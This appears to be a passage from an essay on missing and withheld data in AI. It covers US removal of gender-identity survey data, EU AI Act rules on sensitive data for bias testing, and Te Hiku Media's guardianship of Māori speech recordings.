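In the United States, several federal surveys had begun to ask about gender identity. The 2023 national survey of high school students by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was the first to ask students whether they were transgender, and 3.3 percent said yes. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to recognise only two sexes and to stop asking for gender identity on forms. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, then gave agencies until the end of the month to remove web pages that promoted what the order called "gender ideology".

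Agencies removed whole pages and datasets as well as individual questions. The CDC took down its student survey data, which also covers sexual orientation, diet, drug use and violence. Volunteers had already copied many of the files, as archivists had done with environmental data during Trump's first term.

Doctors for America, a physicians' group, sued, and on 11 February Judge John Bates ordered the health agencies to restore the pages that the group's members relied on. The CDC put its student data back online. The government added a notice rejecting any "gender ideology" in restored pages. In July, Bates ruled that the agencies had acted unlawfully, in part because they had not considered the people who depended on the information. In September, the health department settled a separate case brought by medical groups in Washington State and agreed to restore more than 100 pages and datasets.

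These rulings restored old files but could not supply answers to questions agencies had stopped asking. The Justice Department dropped gender identity from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which records crimes whether or not victims reported them to the police. Such surveys are the main check on police records, as the Bogotá study showed. Researchers can still use the earlier answers about transgender victims, but they can't tell whether victimization has risen or fallen since. The closure of the police misconduct database also prevented new records from being added, though no court ordered that database restored.

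In a 2025 Lancet paper, Janet Freilich and Aaron Kesselheim examined 232 federal health datasets that agencies had modified in the first two months of the new administration. Agencies had substantially changed the wording of 114, and in 106 of these they had replaced "gender" with "sex". They rarely disclosed the change. If a survey asked for gender and the column is now labelled "sex", a programmer who trains a model on the data will misinterpret some people's answers.

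### Documented and expected effects on AI

A 2019 study shows how AI systems fail when their data has no category for a group. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues at the University of Colorado tested commercial programs that label faces as male or female, using Instagram photographs whose owners had described their own gender in hashtags. The programs were right for about 98 percent of women and men who were not transgender, but mislabelled as many as 38 percent of transgender men as women. They mislabelled every non-binary person because their designers had allowed only two labels, so more photographs would not have fixed this error.

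Filtering can also remove such people from training text, as C4's list of banned words did to pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people.

The 2025 removals are expected to make some AI models worse, but nobody appears to have measured such an effect yet. The expectation is reasonable for some uses, such as predicting suicide risk among teenagers. A health department attempting this would have fewer recent records of transgender students to learn from and no national figures to check its results against. The expectation is weak for large language models. They learn about transgender people mostly from ordinary web text, and a missing survey column will hardly affect that. The greater loss is probably in testing, because federal surveys were among the few large samples in which people had described their own gender identity.

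### What the AI Act asks of training data

The European Union has tried to make checking for bias a legal duty. Its AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that scores people for credit or sorts job applications. The current text of the rule on data, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the people and places the system is meant for.

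The article also requires developers to state what they assume their data measures, which might have exposed the flaw in the American health algorithm that treated cost as need. They must look for biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as in the feedback loop in police patrols. They must also identify data gaps that prevent compliance and explain how to address them, so companies have to document such missing datasets.

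European data protection law makes this harder, because it generally forbids companies to process "special categories" of personal data. These include race, ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Gender identity is not named either, though facts that reveal it may fall under another category, such as health. The original AI Act therefore made an exception in Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them and put them on the market) use such data to find and correct bias. The exception did not cover deployers, such as a bank that buys a system.

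The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, changed the exception and the timetable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaces Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a.

| | Original AI Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use sensitive data to test for bias | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of any AI system or model |
| Standard | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |
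| Data duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Data duties for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |

The second row stayed the same only after a dispute. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, rather than strictly necessary. According to the National Law Review, Europe's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 keeping strict necessity and a clearly limited scope. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that Parliament and the member states restored the stricter test.

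The regulation widens the permission because bias can also arise outside high-risk systems or from the way a deployer uses one. It gives the example of scoring tools that help officials decide on permits and licences. But Article 4a expressly does not oblige those other companies and deployers to test for bias.

Anyone who uses the permission must meet six conditions. The first is that no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would serve the purpose. They must also limit reuse of the data and protect it with measures such as pseudonyms, restrict and document access, share it with no other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why they needed it.

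Two of these conditions protect people but make bias harder to audit. If no other party may access the data, an independent auditor can't easily repeat the company's test. Once the company has deleted the data, it has to collect them again to check whether the bias returned after an update.

The permission already applies, so a bank can start testing now, well over a year before the duties begin. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that launches a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid Article 10.

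### Representative of whom?

Article 4a lets a company use sensitive data, but the company still has to obtain it. France's census, for example, does not ask about race, so a French bank has no official table of surnames by race and no ethnic map of French districts. Without these, it can't make even the rough estimates that American regulators use.

Such a bank could show that its data is representative by drawing a random sample of the people it expects to serve. The sample would include every group in roughly the right proportion, even if nobody recorded who belonged to which. For example, a random sample of 10,000 British adults would contain about 50 transgender people. In this limited sense, a company can satisfy the duty without recording the attribute.

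But the company couldn't show how well its model works for those 50 people, because it couldn't find them. Even if it found them, 50 people would be too few for a precise result. Random sampling also fails when the outcome is missing, as with rejected loan applicants.

The strictest reading of Article 10 bars a company from selling a high-risk system if it can't fill an important gap in the data. A looser reading is that "sufficiently" requires only what is practicable, so a company need only document the gap and explain its efforts. The text supports both readings to some extent, and courts have not yet chosen between them. The strict reading would keep untested products off the market, including some that work better than the human decisions they replace, while the looser one could let companies meet the duty with paperwork alone.

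### The auditor and the person on file

The best argument for recording protected attributes is that leaving them out seldom protects people from a model. A model can infer race from an address, and a lender can profit from that inference without seeing it. The people harmed, however, need data to prove the harm. Such records have existed for decades in American mortgage lending without making lending impossible, and regulators told GAO that the data helps them find suspicious lenders quickly. Refusing to collect it leaves the burden of proof on applicants, who have the least evidence.

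The best argument against recording these attributes is that the record may outlast the institution and the government that people gave their answers to. In 1943 the US Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, although they had answered the census on a promise of confidentiality. In 2022 the office of the Texas attorney general asked the state's licensing agency how many people had changed the sex on their driving licences. Officials found more than 16,000 possible cases but could not tell which involved transgender people, because nobody had recorded the reasons. That gap in the data protected those drivers. Security measures could not have replaced that protection, because the request came from the state that held the data.

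The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because an audit doesn't need a permanent file on everyone. Suppose a lender asks a random 2,000 applicants for their race, keeps the answers from its loan staff and deletes them after the analysis. If 300 belong to a minority and the lender approves 60 percent of them and 70 percent of the others, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is small enough to show that the gap is real. Both Regulation B's self-test and Article 4a allow something like this, although Regulation B requires the lender to keep its test records for 25 months. There is a strong case for collecting at least this much data on race in lending, and regulators could require it and ask for the totals.

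The same plan doesn't work for gender identity. If transgender people make up 0.5 percent of the population, 2,000 applicants would include about ten of them, and finding 300 would mean asking 60,000 applicants a question that many would rather not answer when a bank asks. A researcher could instead recruit 300 volunteers through community groups, with their consent and a firm date for deleting their data. That would expose far fewer people, but it would probably miss those most afraid of being identified.

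## Māori speech data and the choice to withhold records

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, holds thousands of hours of recorded speech in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and refuses to give them to large technology companies. The resulting gap is deliberate, unlike the one in Texas's licensing records, which protected transgender drivers by accident. The five tribes to which the station belongs know where the recordings are, so the data is missing only for outsiders who want it.

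### How the language became scarce

From 1867, New Zealand law required state schools for Māori children to teach in English, and many teachers beat pupils for speaking Māori. By a common estimate, 90 percent of Māori schoolchildren were native speakers in 1913 and fewer than 5 percent in 1975. Campaigners have worked to revive the language since the 1970s. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) reports about 71,000 highly proficient speakers and 190,000 people who can hold a conversation in Māori.

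Māori claims over their language rest on the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that the treaty upholds Māori authority over taonga, or treasures, including intangible ones. In 1986 the tribunal that hears complaints under the treaty agreed that the language is a taonga. The tribunal's recommendations seldom bind the government, but Māori groups went on to claim an interest in radio frequencies too. Mahelona (2022) writes in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* that a claim over the frequencies used for 4G phones later funded Te Hiku's research on speech recognition.

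### From radio archive to speech recogniser

Te Hiku went on air in December 1990. Its presenters interviewed elders who had grown up speaking Māori, and its staff taped community meetings. These tapes became the largest archive in the tribal radio network. About 84 percent of the tribes' members live outside the region, according to Te Hiku's own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, so the station put material online in 2014, on a platform it controlled.

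Listeners can't easily search a recording without a transcript, and fluent transcribers work slowly. In 2018 Te Hiku decided to build software to help the transcribers. A speech recogniser learns from audio paired with the correct text, so the station asked people to read aloud phrases it already had in writing. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. They recorded more than 300 hours of speech, or about seven minutes per person.

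Developers usually measure a recogniser by its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the software gets wrong, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that Te Hiku's word error rate fell from 27 to 10 percent as the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours and the model's design improved. In a 200-word news item, that means about 20 errors instead of 54. An IEEE Spectrum article, *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026), gives an accuracy of 92 percent for Māori and 82 percent for speech that mixes Māori and English. Scoop (2024) had already reported the 92 percent figure.

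Te Hiku once held back a new version of its speech recognition model because it misspelled some words spoken by northern speakers, even though its overall error rate had improved. Many northern speakers pronounce "wh" as "h", so that "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions spelled such words correctly, but this one turned "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which means nothing. The engineers suspected that the cause was the 930 hours of English they had just added, because an "h" sound in English is normally written "h". They fixed the problem with about 90 hours of recordings from the 2018 campaign, which had captured many regional accents, and over 500 hours of synthetic mixed-language speech.

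### Guardianship instead of ownership

Te Hiku describes itself as the kaitiaki (guardian) of the recordings, and its licence is named after kaitiakitanga (guardianship). The table compares the licence with two more familiar arrangements.

| | Open licence, such as Creative Commons Attribution | Ordinary ownership | Te Hiku's guardianship licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the material | Anyone who credits the author | Anyone the owner permits | People whose purpose fits Māori customs and values |
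| Who should benefit | No rule | The owner | The people the data came from |
| Grounds for refusing access | None, if users follow the terms | Any | Conflict with Māori customs |

Te Hiku Media has separate versions of its Kaitiakitanga License for different tools. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the programming interface that lets other developers use its speech recogniser. It forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech. Kukutai reports that developers must sign a legally binding agreement before they get access. People who submit recordings remain their guardians, and the licence lets them decide whether Te Hiku may use the recordings to improve its service.

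The terms for Rongo, a pronunciation app, are less generous to the user. Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of everything people share through the app and may train its models on it. Te Hiku's history criticises Google for similar terms, which let Google create new products from what users upload. But Te Hiku answers to the tribes and has promised to return any benefit to the people the data came from.

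Te Hiku shares its tools and recordings on agreed terms. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes a trial of Te Hiku's transcription tool at the university's Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* reports that a government design team asked permission to use the licence for its own cultural material and kept open licences for its general work.

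The licence's main weakness is that guardianship has little standing in court. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. Te Hiku can hold developers to an agreement they signed, but a company can copy audio from a website without signing one. This may be why some other documents rely on ownership instead. The Far North District Council's *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template* declares cultural data the "exclusive intellectual property" of the local Indigenous people, a familiar term in commercial law.

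### Indigenous data sovereignty

The licence applies the broader principle of Indigenous data sovereignty, that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves. Supporters of the principle often cite Article 31 of the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which affirms Indigenous peoples' right to control and develop their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, turned the idea into a charter. The charter asserts Māori rights in data and calls for safeguards, good-quality records, a Māori role in running data stores, Māori-controlled infrastructure and support for Māori digital businesses.

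These rights belong to groups, whereas most privacy law protects individuals. The difference matters for information that several people share. Someone who gives a DNA sample to a genealogy company also reveals facts about cousins who never agreed to share them. An elder can consent to being recorded telling a tribal story, but the story may also belong to many other people.

The movement also demands more data from the state. New Zealand's 2018 census missed nearly a third of Māori, and officials filled the gap with other government records. Tribes had long struggled to get the data they needed for planning. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a tribal data platform let them see Māori vaccination rates by neighbourhood and decide where to send outreach teams. People who want control over their data can therefore consistently object to one missing dataset and defend the absence of another.

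### Whisper and the audio on the web

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a free speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. This was 0.2 percent of the total but more than three times as much as Te Hiku had used for its first model.

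The real amount may be smaller. OpenAI found that most of the audio it had labelled as Welsh for training translation was actually English that its language detector had misidentified. The same could have happened with Māori, and outsiders can't check because OpenAI did not publish the recordings.

Te Hiku's team objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). The programmer Simon Willison highlighted its main questions on his blog: where OpenAI got the data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build a model from that data and release it (Willison, 2023). In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed consulting Māori and then retraining Whisper without their language. The first reply pointed out that the version under discussion handled only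 English. The third version of Whisper's large model, released in late 2023, still transcribes Māori.

According to Best of AI's summary of the Te Hiku post, the station also tried training Whisper further on its own recordings. The resulting model was much more accurate and added punctuation, but Te Hiku said it would not use such a model in its products. It was willing to give up some quality, at least for a time, to avoid relying on audio it believed OpenAI had taken without consent.

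### Which recogniser is better?

The published scores come from different tests. ElevenLabs, a company that sells speech software, reports Māori word error rates of 15.6 percent for its own Scribe v1, 36.5 percent for Whisper large-v3 and 42.3 percent for Google's Gemini Flash 2. It used FLEURS, a multilingual benchmark made from recordings of people reading translated Wikipedia sentences. Te Hiku's 10 percent comes from Te Taumata, a benchmark Te Hiku made from its own archive.

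Duncan and colleagues checked FLEURS as they would a language student's work and found poor grammar, misplaced accents and only four speakers, two of whom pronounced Māori badly. Some speakers also misread their sentences. In one 15-word passage quoted in the paper, the speaker got five words wrong. A recogniser that wrote down exactly what the speaker said would have a word error rate of 33 percent, while one that guessed the intended sentence would have a rate of zero. Duncan and colleagues found that their model got worse on FLEURS as it improved on native speakers.

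Te Taumata has 37 speakers, including four native speakers born before 1930, and three times as many words. It covers interviews, interruptions and formal gatherings, so it is a much better guide to how people talk. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that it has a northern bias. Te Hiku also both built the test and competes in it. The station withholds the recordings to protect the community's control over them. This also keeps other developers from training on the test, but outsiders can't easily verify the 10 percent.

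No public test seems to have compared Te Hiku's current model with the best general models of 2026 on the same natural speech. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) used conversation that mixes English, Māori, Cantonese and Taishanese, but its reference recording is under ten minutes long and centres on one man. General models improved very quickly in Yoruba between 2025 and 2026, so Whisper's old scores probably understate what current general models can do in Māori.

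### New York's identity cards

While Te Hiku keeps its records and controls who hears them, New York City had to decide whether to keep its records at all. In January 2015 it began issuing a municipal identity card, IDNYC, to residents regardless of immigration status. Applicants showed documents such as a foreign passport, and the city stored copies. The city did not ask about immigration status, but someone could use the copies to help guess it. The city offered cardholders free museum memberships, which attracted many citizens, so that having the card would not be a sign of being undocumented.

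The law behind the card gave officials until the end of 2016 to decide whether to keep storing the copies. Carlos Menchaca, a council member who sponsored the law, said the council had planned for the possibility that a hostile president would demand the data. Donald Trump won the election that November after promising mass deportations. By then the city had issued cards to roughly 900,000 people.

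When the city prepared to destroy the copies, two Republican members of the state assembly, Ronald Castorina and Nicole Malliotakis, sued. They argued that the files were public records and that investigators might need them in cases of fraud or terrorism. A judge ordered the city to keep the files while he considered the case, then ruled for the city in April 2017. The city had already stopped keeping copies of new applicants' documents.

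The assembly members were right that, without stored copies, an investigator would find it harder to trace someone who had used false papers. But clerks could check a passport when the applicant presented it, without keeping a copy for years. Better security would not have removed the risk, since the federal government might still have obtained a court order for the files.

Destroying records can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. When Congress offered legal status to many undocumented immigrants in 1986, applicants had to prove that they had lived in the country continuously since before 1982. If Congress did this again, a dated city file could help someone who had lost their own papers. That possibility seems remote compared with the danger of deportation, but the city could not recover the files if destroying them turned out to be a mistake.

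### The case for withholding, and its costs

Te Hiku can still release its recordings later, but it could not undo a release because copies would keep circulating, as they did after Microsoft withdrew its face dataset. While Te Hiku keeps control, a company that wants the archive has to negotiate. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), Māori technologist Amber Craig warns that value leaves the community when people keep giving data to firms that "don't care about us".

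Withholding the recordings may leave Māori speakers with worse tools. Someone who dictates a message in Māori will probably use whatever recogniser their phone offers, and Te Hiku's experiment with Whisper suggests that its recordings could make such products much better. Te Hiku does offer its own transcription and pronunciation tools. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Scoop that OpenAI and Google build theirs without proficient Māori speakers, and a learner who copies a badly trained assistant will pick up its mistakes.

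This reply is strong for the tools Te Hiku has built but weaker for others. Te Hiku's team is small, and Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) says that the team can't answer every request and puts Indigenous communities first. A developer who wants to add Māori to a hearing aid or a school reading program may have to wait. The work also depends on outside money. Papa Reo, Te Hiku's project to build language tools that other Indigenous peoples can also use, has a seven-year government grant that began in 2020.

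Critics could also accuse Te Hiku of taking from the open-source world without giving back, since it built its first recogniser with Mozilla's free software. Te Hiku anticipates this in its licence, arguing that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology, so an open release mainly helps companies that already have engineers and computers. That is plausible for thousands of hours of audio, which are of little use without such resources, but less convincing for a finished recogniser, which a teacher or a small Māori business could run.

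Withholding an archive does not protect recordings that are already online, as Whisper's training data shows. Husband (2026), in *AI Music Scraping Sparks Fears for Indigenous Cultural Rights*, reports similar worries about Māori, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander songs. Still, the web is a poor substitute for the recordings Te Hiku has withheld. Few recordings of people born before 1930 are likely to be online with transcripts checked by language experts, and a developer would most need these recordings to reproduce the older sound of the language.

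The hardest objection concerns who may speak for the language. The five northern tribes have a good claim to decide about interviews with their own elders. They have a weaker claim to decide for a speaker in Wellington who would like every phone to understand Māori. Nobody can give or refuse consent on behalf of all 190,000 people who can hold a conversation in it, and their leaders emphasise different things. Dan Te Whenua Walker, a Māori technology leader, wants Māori to help shape AI and not merely consume it, according to Tukaki (2026), in *Who Owns the Future?*

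Claims to control a single voice are easier to settle than claims to control a whole language. Te Taka Keegan, a University of Waikato researcher, has a model that reproduces the voice of a woman named Katipa. He chose not to release it and is discussing its future with her three tribes, because he thinks they should be its guardians instead of the university. The people deciding have a clear connection to the voice. A connection of that kind supports Te Hiku's control over particular recordings better than it would support a veto over any use of the language.

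### When withholding protects people

An institution can also claim to be protecting people when it declines to keep or release records. Asking who decided, who benefits and who could reverse the decision helps in judging such a claim.

| Records | Who decided | Who mainly benefits | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's recordings | A broadcaster that belongs to five tribes | The tribes and other Māori speakers | The tribes, at any time |
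| New York's copies of documents | City officials | Undocumented cardholders | Nobody, once the files are gone |
| The race of Broadway casts | Theatre owners and producers | Theatre owners and producers | The same people, or volunteers who count for themselves |

On Broadway, the people who declined to collect the figures were those the figures might have embarrassed. In New York, officials decided on behalf of cardholders, most of whom had no direct say. But the officials gained little from the decision and had announced the possibility before anyone applied. Te Hiku's decision comes closest to one made by the people on the tapes. Many of them chose to take part, and their descendants belong to the tribes that run Te Hiku.

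Te Hiku concedes in its history that communities sometimes guard knowledge so closely that they keep it from their own people. Its online platform reduces that risk by letting members who live far away listen to local Māori speech. It would be harder to decide what to do if a woman wanted to release her grandmother's interview to everyone, against the wishes of the rest of the tribe. The licence leaves such decisions to Māori custom, so the outcome would depend on how much weight the tribe gave to her wishes.
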